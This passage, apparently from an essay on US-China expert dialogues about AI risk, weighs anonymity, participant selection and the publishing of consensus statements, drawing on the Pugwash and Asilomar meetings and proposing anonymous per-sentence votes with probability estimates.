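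The comparison with the IPCC is limited because glaciologists can measure how fast ice is moving, and a better model will eventually show who was right. IPCC authors also summarise a scientific literature that exists whether or not they attend the meeting. Participants in an AI dialogue mostly contribute their own judgement, so who is invited matters more. Cautious drafting could make their statements too mild, while the selection of participants could make them too alarming, and the two biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

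### Keeping speakers anonymous

Guest and colleagues think non-attribution is worthwhile in unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. It lets people speak freely, and the Federal Reserve's records provide some evidence of this benefit. It also stops a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. If a Chinese official's adviser suggests inspections of data centres, American politicians may reject the idea immediately, but they might consider it if it came from the group.

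They acknowledge that confidentiality can reduce accountability in "significant and harmful ways", and suspect that it would often do more harm than good in meetings between governments. They are less sure about keeping the attendance list secret. Secrecy protects people who would be criticised for going, but public attendance can give a dialogue credibility, so they suggest announcing only some of the names. A partial list may be the worst option for a reader trying to detect selection, because the organisers will naturally announce the most impressive guests.

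Earlier scientific meetings illustrate reasons for both privacy and openness. From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs to discuss nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear that critics would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges, which suggests why participants in such meetings might want privacy. In 1975, scientists met to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering at Asilomar, where the AI conference was held four decades later, and invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this made their recommendations more legitimate because nobody could dismiss the conference as secretive.

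Guest and colleagues also recommend that organisers consider publishing an account of the dialogue. They hope this will create common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried, so that neither side neglects safety because it believes the other won't reciprocate. To do this, the account must be accurate about how widely participants share the worry. If American officials believe that Chinese experts are unanimous and later discover that half of them signed out of politeness, the next statement will have less effect.

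The strongest objections to the Rule concern who said what, and organisers can answer some of them without naming anyone. Before the signing, they could hold an anonymous vote on each sentence of the draft and ask every participant to write down the probability or date they have in mind. The final text would show the tally beside each claim. A sentence that 28 of 30 people support, with estimates between 10% and 30%, would deserve a legislator's attention. If the estimates ranged from 0.1% to 40%, the participants would at least know that they disagreed about the risk despite agreeing on the wording.
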